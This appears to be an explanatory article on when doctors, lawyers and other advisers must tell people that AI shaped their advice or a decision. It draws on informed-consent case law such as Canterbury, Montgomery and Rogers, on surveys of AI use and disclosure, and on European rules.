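# Material AI influence: when people must be told that AI shaped advice or a decision

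## The question and the terms it needs

Material AI influence means, roughly, that an artificial intelligence system has shaped advice, or a decision about someone, enough that the person concerned ought to be told. Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers, employers and lenders all use AI in their work, and for much of that use, such as checking spelling, nobody would expect an announcement. In other cases, AI may supply the reason a patient has an operation or an applicant does not get an interview. Lawmakers, courts and professional bodies disagree about where between these cases the duty to tell the person begins. Discussion usually starts with medicine, because American courts have spent some sixty years working out what a doctor must tell a patient before treatment.

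Glenn Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out the medical problem with a hypothetical case. A man with prostate cancer has two main options, active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and hold off treating it, and radical prostatectomy, an operation to remove the prostate. His physician recommends the operation. She takes her time, explains the steps of the surgery, and warns him that it may leave him impotent or incontinent. She does not tell him that she reached her recommendation using a machine-learning system, which analysed his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his health record and recommended surgery. In a variant of the case, the physician overrules the system and does not tell him that either.

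Whether she has wronged him depends on three separate questions: did the AI output influence the recommendation, is that influence a material fact, and who, if anyone, is owed disclosure of it?

An AI output is whatever the system produces for someone to use, such as a score, ranking, prediction, recommendation, summary or draft. Its influence is the difference it makes to a decision or to how someone reaches it. Cohen stipulates this influence in the main version of the prostate case, but it is harder to establish in real cases. The physician may have favoured surgery before she opened the program, so that the output only confirmed her view. An output may also influence a physician who rejects it. Cohen notes that "overruling" an AI covers different arrangements. In one hospital, the recommendation is information that a physician may ignore. In another, it is the default, and a physician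 who departs from it has to record the fact, consult a colleague or go before a committee. An insurer might refuse to pay for whatever the system did not recommend. It would be odd to describe an output's influence in the same way for a physician who simply ignored it and one who had to go before a committee to overrule it.

IDx-DR, a device that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed onto the market in 2018, is at the far end. It screens patients for a diabetic eye disease and issues a result, either "refer" or "rescreen in a year", without a clinician interpreting the image, so the AI's influence is clear.

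A fact is material when it is important enough to a decision that a duty to disclose it arises. Influence alone does not make a fact material. In Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues give examples of tools that affect treatment but that doctors do not usually discuss with patients: automatic readers of electrocardiograms, rule-based risk classifiers, and the summaries in UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians. They ask whether AI tools should be treated the same way. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) say that a spelling aid nobody notices and a risk estimate that changes the recommended treatment do not call for the same conversation. They propose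 that AI influence is material when the output serves as a reason for choosing, ruling out or prioritising a clinical option, or for deciding how urgent the care is or what follow-up it needs. Few people would disagree about the two extremes, but cases in the middle are harder to sort, even with this test. For example, if a summary of the patient's record happened to put one test result at the top, the physician may not know whether that gave her a reason for any of these choices.

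A fact can also matter to a patient when the output changed nothing. The man whose physician overruled the system might well want to know that it had favoured surveillance, just as he might want to know if a second doctor had disagreed. Whether the law would count such a fact as material depends on the standard applied. *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice* (Kohn, 2024) describes two that American courts use: what a reasonable patient would find significant, and what competent physicians would disclose.

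In the prostate case, the person owed disclosure seems clearly to be the patient. He is a principal, a person on whose behalf someone else acts, as are a law firm's client and the user of an AI agent that books travel or manages investments. The physician is the patient's adviser. She recommends a course of action, which she may use AI to work out, and he decides. Some writers want to extend similar duties to the companies that build AI assistants. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), for instance, argues for a duty of candour under which a developer would have to give users the material facts they need to protect their own interests, both at the start of the relationship and whenever the developer changes the system in a way that matters to them.

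A job applicant whom an employer screens with AI is an affected person, meaning someone about whom an institution decides. The employer is not advising her or acting for her. A patient can use what he learns to accept the treatment, refuse it or see another doctor. An applicant who learns that a score led to her rejection can at most correct an error in it, ask for a human to look again, or complain.

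The same person can be both a principal and an affected person. Suppose the prostate patient's insurer runs its own AI system and refuses to pay for the operation because of the result. The patient is a principal in relation to his physician, but an affected person in relation to the insurer's decision. We can't infer the insurer's duty of disclosure directly from the physician's, even if both used the same software.

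### What a patient has to prove

Informed consent is the rule that a patient's agreement to treatment counts only if the doctor has first given the patient the information needed to decide. It is both an ethical and a legal principle, and its legal force comes largely from lawsuits. Cohen recounts that before the early 1960s, American law did not recognise that a doctor could be liable for failing to tell a patient about risks and benefits. The claim grew out of battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission, but courts now treat it as negligence, a failure to take the care the law requires.

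An informed consent claim is separate from a claim of botched surgery. A surgeon may choose the right operation, perform it flawlessly and still lose the case, because the patient is suing over what she failed to tell him. Pope, in *Informed Consent*, divides the claim into four elements. The doctor must have had a duty to disclose the information (duty) and failed to disclose it (breach). A risk she left out must then have occurred and hurt the patient (injury). The patient must also show that proper disclosure would have changed his choice and so spared him the injury (causation). In the version Cohen uses, causation depends on what the patient, or a prudent person in his place, would have done. Emergencies and a few other exceptions excuse the doctor.

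The prostate case shows how those elements apply. If the operation leaves the man incontinent, he can't make the ordinary complaint that his physician hid the risk that later materialised, because she warned him about it. She withheld the origin of her recommendation, which is a different kind of fact, so he would have to persuade a court that her duty to disclose covered it. He would then have to show that, had he known about the system, he would have chosen surveillance or sought another opinion that led him to it. If he would have had the surgery anyway, he loses. If the surgery went well, he has no injury to sue over.

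Some American states also confine the legal duty to surgery and other invasive procedures. Cohen's other example is a physician who uses a machine-learning tool to estimate a man's risk of contracting HIV and then recommends preventive medication. In those states, the physician would have no informed-consent duty to discuss the medication, let alone the tool.

A doctor can breach her duty to inform a patient and never face a successful claim, because the patient was not injured or the breach did not cause the injury. Lawsuits are therefore a rather imprecise way to find out what patients ought to be told. Most of the legal argument about AI concerns the duty, which is the element that materiality bears on.

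### Telling, explaining and asking

People who call for "disclosure" of AI may mean notice, explanation, or consent. Notice is the least demanding and means that the physician tells the patient she used an AI system in forming her recommendation. An explanation also covers how the system worked or what it contributed in this patient's case. Asking for consent means giving the patient a chance to refuse the use of AI.

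Notice takes one sentence, but an explanation can be hard or even impossible to give. Cohen treats the amount of detail as a separate question that arises only once some disclosure is due. It includes whether the physician must say which of the patient's characteristics drove the result, and whether she must say that the system is opaque, if it is. With some machine-learning systems, nobody, including the people who built them, knows exactly which factors produced a given recommendation. A physician using such a system can honestly give notice but can explain very little beyond the evidence that the system tends to be right.

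Consent causes more confusion, partly because the patient is already consenting to something. He has a right to accept or reject the operation whether or not he knows about the AI. A right to have his case considered without AI would be new and broader. Cohen imagines a future in which hardly any physician makes a diagnosis without AI. A patient could still formally refuse its use, but refusing might mean going without care. This doesn't trouble Cohen much if the AI produces better results, since patients have no claim to superseded tests either. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, find that writers also use the phrase "consent for medical AI" in different senses. Some mean consent to the operation, some mean the question of whether the AI's role is material to that consent, and others mean permission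 to process the patient's health data. A hospital might therefore have a signed data form without having told the patient whether a person or an AI recommended his surgery.

Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a physician with credible reason to think an AI system is faulty cannot make its use acceptable by getting the patient's permission. On this view, evidence that a system is safe and effective must come before any question of consent.

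European law keeps notice, explanation and consent fairly distinct. A 2025 Italian statute requires doctors to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026). The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which is a right to explanation of some kind. It also gives them a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* interprets this to mean that a patient may have to consent explicitly before an AI system decides on diagnosis or treatment without meaningful human input. Ankolekar points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that neither the privacy regulation nor the EU's newer AI Act specifies what would count as a meaningful explanation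 in a clinic.

The question is difficult partly because people want disclosure for different reasons. In *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025) propose three: to let patients know what is happening in their care, to educate them and build trust, and to meet the standards for informed consent. A poster in the waiting room might serve the first purpose fairly well, but it would do little to inform a patient's choice between surgery and monitoring.

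### How many advisers use AI, and how many clients know

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% had adopted at least one AI tool, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of the reported use differs considerably from Cohen's case. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A research summary can change a recommendation just as a diagnostic score can, but the survey does not show how often either did.

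Many US patients don't know whether AI has been used in their care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Asked whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Of those who said yes, 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it. Among all adults, 53% thought they had little or no say in the use of AI in their care. These three questions correspond quite closely to notice, explanation and consent, and in each case most of the people asked did not report having it.

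Lawyers have taken up AI at a similar pace. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years, and that legal research was the most common purpose. Their clients seem no better informed than patients. The Law Gazette reported that in a 2026 survey in the UK and Ireland, 89% of legal professionals used AI in some capacity, while 7% of clients recalled their lawyer disclosing the use of AI in their matter. The survey came from Clio, which sells software to law firms. It polled lawyers and members of the public separately, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how often lawyers conceal their use of AI. Some of those clients' lawyers may not have used AI, and some clients may have forgotten a disclosure. Professional buyers of legal services are often uninformed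 too. According to Thomson Reuters' *Great AI disconnect*, 68% of corporate legal professionals do not know whether their outside law firms are using AI.

Judges have rarely had to rule on when people must be told that AI shaped advice or a decision. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said of the law on doctors and AI that "we have limited case law" (Medical Economics, *Inside AI malpractice law*, 2025).

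## How courts decide what a patient must be told

None of the leading cases on informed consent involves AI. In each, a doctor recommended a treatment without mentioning a risk or an alternative, and the patient was harmed. The courts had to decide whether the missing fact was material. They have disagreed mostly about whether to judge that by what other doctors would disclose (the professional standard) or by what a reasonable patient would find significant (the reasonable-patient standard).

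### The professional standard

Irma Natanson had breast cancer, and after a surgeon removed her left breast in 1955, she had radiation treatment as a precaution. The hospital used radioactive cobalt, a technique that was then new and much more powerful than X-rays. She lost skin, cartilage and bone from parts of her chest, and blamed an excessive dose. Her radiologist, John Kline, testified that he had taken a "calculated risk". Natanson and her husband said he had never mentioned any danger, and he remembered little of the conversation. A jury found for Kline, but in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960) the Supreme Court of Kansas ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had not instructed the jury about a doctor's duty to explain the dangers of a treatment.

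The court then limited that duty. A doctor has to disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in the same or similar circumstances, and how she does so is mainly a matter of medical judgement. Kansas had no earlier case directly on point, and the court made clear that a doctor could not say nothing, as Kline apparently had, so the standard was less deferential than it sounds now. But the court rejected the rule of full disclosure that Natanson wanted, reasoning that a doctor who listed every remote danger might frighten a patient out of a fairly safe operation, or make the operation riskier by upsetting him.

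English courts used a more lenient version, the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper. A surgeon who does not warn a patient of a risk is therefore not negligent if some respectable surgeons would not warn of it either, even if others would. The House of Lords applied the test to warnings in *Sidaway* (1985). An operation on Mrs Sidaway's spine to relieve persistent pain in her neck, shoulder and arm had left her severely disabled. It carried a 1% to 2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots. She lost her case, although the High Court of Australia observed in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) that her claim would have failed anyway, because she had no reliable evidence that the surgeon had given no warning.

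The judges in *Sidaway* disagreed on how far to defer to doctors. Lord Diplock thought that choosing which risks to mention took as much professional skill as choosing the treatment. Lord Bridge mostly agreed, but he would have let a judge require a warning that was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no prudent doctor would omit it. His example was an operation with a 10% risk of a stroke. Lord Scarman rejected the *Bolam* test for warnings and proposed a reasonable-patient standard.

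The best defence of the professional standard is that most patients can do little with a bare list of risks. A patient who hears that an operation may damage his nerves does not know how likely this is, how bad it would be, or whether he faces something worse if he refuses. His doctor knows these things and has probably seen other patients react to the same news. Lord Diplock added that an unprompted warning could only deter a patient from treatment that an expert thought was good for him.

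The rule is also predictable. A doctor can find out before she operates what her colleagues tell their patients, but not what a jury will later consider significant. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that lawsuits would become less predictable without the *Bolam* test, because patients found the test so difficult to overcome. So the rule was predictable partly because doctors were likely to win.

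### Why other courts preferred the patient's point of view

In December 1958, nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not ask about the operation. His mother asked whether it was serious, and Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He sued, and still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later.

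Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies could be expected to cause paralysis, even without a fall. He did not think it was good practice to tell patients this, because it might put them off surgery they needed. Canterbury offered no evidence about what surgeons customarily disclosed, and the trial judge ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). It doubted that doctors had a real custom about what to disclose, since patients differ so much. Doctors who testified to a custom might only be giving their own opinions, and a court might mistake the absence of any custom for a settled practice of silence. The court's main objection was that the decision to have treatment belongs to the patient. A surgeon knows from his training how often a laminectomy causes paralysis, but that training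 doesn't qualify him to decide whether a young man should accept the risk to be rid of back pain. Patients would still need medical experts to prove what the risks were, but not to prove that those risks mattered.

Under the court's test, a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor is responsible only for what she knows or should know about that position. The court considered it unrealistic to make doctors discuss every risk, however remote. It also declined to make them disclose whatever a particular patient would have thought important, since they would have to guess what that was. The court left a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was serious enough to require a warning, and did not itself hold Spence liable.

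The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a reasonable-patient standard in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), which concerned an operation with a 10% risk of stroke. In a passage that the Australian judges later quoted with approval, the court said that letting medical evidence settle which risks are material would let the medical profession decide the whole question of disclosure. Robertson (1991), in *Informed Consent Ten Years Later*, points out that this standard was unusual because Canadian courts had traditionally measured practitioners in every other area of professional liability against other reasonable practitioners.

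In *Rogers*, the High Court of Australia explained why advice should be judged differently from diagnosis and treatment. During diagnosis and treatment, the patient contributes little beyond describing his symptoms and history, so it makes sense to judge the doctor by medical skill. But the patient has to choose whether to be treated, and he can't choose sensibly without information from the doctor. The judges thought it illogical to consider only the doctor's perspective when deciding how much the patient needed to know.

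The UK was late to make the change formally, although English courts had been moving away from *Bolam* in disclosure cases since the late 1990s. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court pointed to patients who read about their conditions online and to professional guidance that already told doctors to explain the options. It also criticised *Bolam* for protecting doctors who thought they owed their patients less respect. Doctors who disagree about treatment may belong to different schools of medical thought, but those who disagree about whether to mention a risk may differ only in how much respect they think they owe their patients.

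The court agreed that patients who would rather trust their doctor than hear what might go wrong could decline the discussion. It answered the objection that consultations are short on time by saying that the law had to make hurried doctors pause. It also suggested that patients who had knowingly accepted a risk might be less inclined to sue. That was a guess, but Canadian experience gives some reason not to fear a large rise in claims. A decade after *Reibl*, Robertson concluded that the decision had had very little effect on the frequency or severity of malpractice claims.

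In the United States, *Canterbury* took a minority view in 1972, when most courts that had addressed the question tied disclosure to medical custom. The states are now split roughly evenly between the two standards, though exact counts vary because a few states combine elements of both. A patient in one state may therefore have a legal right to hear about a risk that a doctor in another state can legally leave out.

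### Why no percentage will do

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick in the pelvis during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, knew this and did not tell her. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and believed that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick. It took twelve minutes to deliver him after his head appeared, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

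The Scottish courts rejected the claim because they focused on the chance of grave injury to the baby. Even when the shoulders stick, the risk of damage to the nerves of the arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord is below 0.1%. The Supreme Court focused on the dystocia itself, which is also an emergency for the mother. Doctors may have to push the baby back for a caesarean or cut through a joint in her pelvis. A planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. Viewing the risk this way, the judges had no doubt that McLellan should have disclosed it.

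The risk in *Rogers* was far smaller. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an accident at the age of nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight to it. About one such operation in 14,000 leads to sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that can affect the other eye, though evidence suggested the chance was slightly higher after an injury like hers. Whitaker developed the condition and lost the sight in her left eye, and the operation did not improve her right eye. She won A$808,564.38 in damages.

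Other decisions are just as hard to reconcile with a numerical threshold. The table below compares the three cases with some earlier American cases that the D.C. Circuit collected in a footnote and two Canadian cases that Robertson describes.

| Undisclosed risk | Likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia in a diabetic mother (*Montgomery*) | 9–10% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
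| Death, paralysis or other injury (*Bowers v. Talmage*) | 3% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Loss of an eye (*Yeates v. Harms*) | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Paralysis after a laminectomy (*Canterbury*) | about 1% | Question for a jury |
| Loss of hearing (*Scott v. Wilson*) | 1% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Perforated oesophagus (*Starnes v. Taylor*) | 0.2–0.4% | Doctor not liable |
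| Contraceptive device perforating the womb (*Rolof v. Morris*) | 0.1% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Sympathetic ophthalmia (*Rogers*) | about 0.007% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Fatal reaction to a dye used in a scan (*Meyer Estate v. Rogers*) | 0.001–0.0025% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Aplastic anaemia (*Stottlemire v. Cawood*) | about 0.0001% | Doctor not liable |

The comparison is rough because the older American cases predate *Canterbury*'s test, and a doctor can escape liability for other reasons, such as the patient already knowing of the danger. Still, no single cut-off could produce these results.

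In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that judges cannot reduce materiality to percentages. They must also consider how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much he stands to gain from the treatment, and the alternatives and their risks. Whitaker, for example, could have declined the operation and kept one working eye. In *Wyatt v Curtis* (2003), an English appeal judge made a related point about a 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage. A doctor might well call that chance insubstantial, but to the pregnant woman it was a new danger added to the ordinary ones, perhaps doubling them.

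### What most people would want to know and what this patient cares about

Whitaker had questioned her surgeon "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it, and the hospital notes recorded her fear that someone would operate on the wrong eye. But she never asked whether surgery on her right eye could harm the left. Some doctors thought a surgeon needed to mention this risk, known as sympathetic ophthalmia, only to a patient who asked that exact question. The judges found this view curious, since a patient would have to know a good deal about eye surgery to think of the question.

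The High Court of Australia's test has two limbs. Under the objective limb, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. Under the subjective limb, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The UK Supreme Court adopted both limbs in *Montgomery*.

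The objective limb already accounts for much of the patient's situation. Whitaker's blindness was part of her "position" because anyone with one working eye has reason to fear losing it. The subjective limb covers concerns that most people in that position would not share. For example, a man might tell his surgeon that he minds the thought of a small scar more than the pain he came in with. His surgeon would then have to mention the scar, even though most patients would put up with it. If he didn't tell her and she had no other reason to suspect his concern, she would not be at fault for failing to mention the scar.

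The limbs overlap in practice. The trial judge in *Rogers* was not satisfied that good practice required a warning to a patient who showed no desire for information, so he relied on the concern Whitaker had shown. The High Court thought she might also have succeeded on the objective limb, but she had not challenged the judge's finding. Robertson found that few Canadian courts paid much attention to what the doctor knew, and that they usually considered only whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would want the information.

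Courts have differed on how clearly a patient must express a concern before a doctor has to address it. Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish courts thought this too general to require an answer about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and criticised any rule that made disclosure depend on the patient asking the right question. It reasoned that the patients who know least are the least able to ask, and that many feel intimidated by their doctors. The D.C. Circuit had similarly said in 1972 that a doctor has to volunteer the information a patient needs.

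All of these tests concern risks and treatments. They do not settle whether a doctor must also disclose facts about herself, such as her experience or a financial interest, or disclose that software helped her reach her advice.

### When a doctor may say nothing

Courts using either standard excuse doctors from disclosing risks in an emergency. If a patient is unconscious and delay would harm him more than the treatment might, the doctor can treat him without consent, although the D.C. Circuit expected her to seek a relative's consent if she had time. She also doesn't have to explain dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection after surgery, or those the patient has already discovered. A patient can also tell her he doesn't want to hear the risks.

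Therapeutic privilege, which is more controversial, allows a doctor to withhold information when hearing it would harm the patient. In *Natanson*, the Supreme Court of Kansas thought a doctor could probably conceal a diagnosis of cancer from an unstable or severely depressed patient if the news would seriously endanger his recovery. *Canterbury* extends the privilege to patients whom a warning would leave too ill or distraught to decide rationally.

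Doctors could misuse the privilege by invoking it whenever they expect a patient to make what they consider a bad choice. Spence had said that a warning might put patients off surgery they needed, and McLellan that it would lead them to ask for caesareans. Both courts held that such a fear did not justify withholding the warning. Under *Canterbury*, the doctor must produce evidence that the privilege applies, and nothing suggested that the patient in that case was too fragile to hear about the risk. In the UK, a doctor must reasonably believe that disclosure would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health. In *Rogers*, Justice Gaudron would have gone further and limited the privilege to medical emergencies and cases where the patient could not take in or properly weigh the information.

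Doctors in Canada have rarely succeeded in claiming therapeutic privilege, the argument that a patient's emotional condition justified being less specific about the risks. Robertson found only one reported case in which a court accepted it. One Ontario trial judge had decided that the privilege was not part of Canadian law.

### Which alternatives a doctor must mention

*Montgomery* requires doctors to tell patients about "reasonable alternative" treatments as well as risks, but it did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch had twice gone into hospital with chest pains and seen the same consultant cardiologist. She did not prescribe non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (painkillers such as ibuprofen) because in her professional judgement they were not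 appropriate for him, and she did not discuss them with him. He later died, and his family argued that the drugs were a reasonable alternative she should have discussed.

The court unanimously ruled against them. Crown Office Chambers explains in *McCulloch* (2023) that the *Bolam* test determines whether an alternative is reasonable, though under a later case, *Bolitho*, a court can reject medical opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. The doctor therefore first uses her professional judgement to identify the reasonable treatments. She must then tell the patient about all of them, including those she would not choose herself, and about their material risks. The reasonable-patient standard applies at this second step. In Cohen's example of the man with prostate cancer, surveillance and surgery are both accepted options, so a British physician could not mention only surgery, even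 if she preferred it or her software recommended it.

Courts thus still apply the professional standard as part of the patient standard. If some respectable cardiologists would have offered the anti-inflammatory drugs and other, equally respectable cardiologists thought them pointless, a doctor from the second group would not have to mention the drugs, even to a patient who would very much have liked to know that doctors disagreed.

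A good argument for this is that deciding what might work for a patient is a medical question, and a doctor can't be expected to discuss every treatment that anyone might recommend. Lady Hale had already said in *Montgomery* that a patient cannot force her doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate. Some Ontario judges took a similar view of alternatives in the 1980s. In one case that Robertson quotes, the judge would have limited the duty to procedures the physician thought offered some advantage.

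But it is hard to keep a doctor's values out of her view of what is reasonable. Lady Hale suspected that McLellan opposed caesareans partly because she thought vaginal birth morally preferable. A doctor with a similar moral objection to another treatment might consider it unreasonable and never mention it. If enough colleagues shared her view, the *Bolam* test would protect her unless a court found their reasoning illogical.

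### Whether the patient would have chosen differently

Patients who prove that a doctor withheld a material fact often still lose because they can't prove causation, meaning that a warning would have changed their choice. Some courts apply a subjective test, based on what this patient would have done, while others apply an objective test, based on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done.

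The D.C. Circuit chose the objective test in *Canterbury* because it did not want a doctor's liability to depend on whether a jury believed the patient's claim that he would have refused the operation. By the time of the trial, the patient has suffered the injury, and his claim is little more than a guess, perhaps influenced by bitterness. This worry is reasonable, but the test is hard to reconcile with the court's statement in the same opinion that a patient may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to him. A patient whose reason is sincere but unusual may fail the objective test even though he would certainly have refused.

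In *Reibl*, the court tried to address this difficulty with a modified objective test, under which judges imagine a reasonable person in the patient's particular circumstances. According to an extract from the judgment published by Alexi, a legal research company, Reibl was about eighteen months from earning his pension. The surgery was not an emergency, and without it he risked a stroke at some uncertain time in the future. A reasonable man in that situation might well have waited. The Supreme Court of Canada later confirmed the modified test in *Arndt v. Smith*.

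Canadian patients have usually lost under it. Robertson examined 117 cases, beginning with *Reibl*, in which a patient claimed that a doctor had negligently failed to disclose something. The courts dismissed the informed-consent claim in 82% of them. By comparison, patients won about 54% of all Canadian malpractice cases that went to trial between 1976 and 1986. In 45 of the cases Robertson examined, the court found that the doctor had negligently failed to disclose something, but in 25 of those the patient lost on causation. A Saskatchewan court awarded one such patient $5,000 in "nominal damages", but this was unusual.

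Judges often reasoned that a sensible patient trusts her doctor and would have followed the recommendation even after hearing the risks. Some relied on doctors' evidence that most of their patients went ahead after being told. In *Reibl*, the Supreme Court of Canada had refused to let doctors decide what patients should hear. Robertson objects that trial judges undid much of this by presuming that patients would do whatever their doctors advised. His figures are 35 years old and come from one country, but any court that assumes patients follow advice will tend to reach the same results.

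British courts have been more willing to relax the requirement that patients prove causation. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon did not warn a woman of a small risk of nerve damage, and the damage occurred. Had he warned her, she would have taken further advice and might have had the same operation later, at the same risk. A majority of the House of Lords still held that she had established causation.

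Montgomery did not need that ruling, because the UK Supreme Court decided that she had proved her case. The trial judge had not believed that she would have chosen a caesarean, and the Scottish appeal judges upheld his finding. But McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for one if she had known about the risk, "as would any diabetic today". The Supreme Court relied heavily on this evidence, which few patients can expect from the doctor they are suing.

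## Facts about the adviser and the method of advice

Unlike the patients in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, Cohen's prostate patient heard about the risks of his treatment. He did not hear about the AI system behind his physician's recommendation. Knowing about it might change how much he trusts her advice and whether he asks another doctor, but it would not change his chance of becoming incontinent or make surveillance any safer.

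Some American judges speak broadly of material "information", but most still look only at the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each. Cohen therefore looks for guidance in less typical lawsuits, in which patients complained about a doctor's inexperience, a substitute surgeon or a financial interest.

### Inexperience

Donna Johnson became quadriplegic after Richard Kokemoor operated on an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in her brain. She had asked about his experience, and he had said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times. Hers was in fact a more difficult type than those he had handled. According to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1994), her side presented evidence at trial that the risk of a bad outcome was about 10% with a master surgeon, 15% on average, and 20% to 30% with Kokemoor.

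The jury found for Johnson, but the appeal judges reversed the trial court. The Wisconsin Supreme Court then sided with her in *Johnson Ex Rel. Adler v. Kokemoor* (1996), and Justice Abrahamson's opinion sent the case back to the trial court only on the question of damages. The court thought a reasonable person in Johnson's position would have considered Kokemoor's limited experience material, because it affected her risk. According to an official summary reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, when physicians have substantially different success rates and a reasonable person would consider that material, a court may admit statistics on the relative risk. The case is therefore closer to the classic ones than it first appears. Johnson still needed to know how likely the operation was to hurt her, and the national average did not reflect her risk with Kokemoor.

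A few other courts have agreed. In *Andersen v. Khanna* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court considered a case about a heart procedure that was harder than a transplant. The surgeon had no experience or specific training in it, and the court held that a jury could find those facts material.

Most courts have refused to go this far, usually because they hold that only information about the procedure itself is material. The Hawaii Supreme Court found no duty to disclose a lack of board certification, and Connecticut's found none to disclose earlier poor performance. In *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, Hall (2024) finds their reluctance understandable. He is helping to draft a Restatement, an influential summary of American law, for the American Law Institute. If a doctor harms someone by attempting a treatment she is not competent to give, the patient can already sue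 for ordinary malpractice. Hall thinks it unrealistic and intrusive to make competent doctors volunteer unflattering facts about themselves as well, and the draft he describes does not require it. This reasoning is weaker in a case like Johnson's, because a surgeon may be competent enough to avoid a malpractice claim and still expose patients to twice the risk they would face with the best surgeon available.

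AI could raise the same issue if a system made a bad outcome more likely, but hospitals normally adopt AI expecting it to make bad outcomes less likely. Cohen considers a different parallel, which he finds weak. IDx-DR, a device that screens for diabetic eye disease, lets a primary care doctor do work that would otherwise need a specialist. Without the device, she would arguably be unqualified to do that work, so perhaps she should disclose that she depends on it.

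Two decisions about unfamiliar equipment are closer to the case of AI because they concern a tool. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut appeals court held that a patient would want to know that her dentist did not know the equipment well and that the office was not ready for business. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a child on a ventilator needed a scan on another floor of a Utah hospital. The hospital had no mobile ventilator, so staff used one that was there for a sales demonstration. It failed on the way, and the child died shortly afterwards. The Utah Court of Appeals held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment. Cohen notes that other courts have made little use of the decision. It would best fit a hospital that lets physicians rely on an AI system it has not tested well on its own patients.

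### A substitute surgeon

Mr Perna needed surgery for kidney stones and asked for Dr Pirozzi, a urologist. Pirozzi belonged to a group whose doctors shared their patients and decided just before each operation who would perform it. Nothing suggested that Perna knew this. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while he was off duty, unaware that the consent form named him.

In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. Perna had agreed to let Pirozzi operate on him, but Pirozzi's colleagues did it instead. Perna did not have to show that they were worse surgeons, because he had consented only to surgery by Pirozzi. The court treated his claim against the colleagues as battery and his claim against Pirozzi as a breach of the duty of care.

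The Oklahoma Supreme Court relied more on risk in *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017). It required a doctor to get the patient's consent before having a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation, if doing so exposes the patient to a heightened risk of injury.

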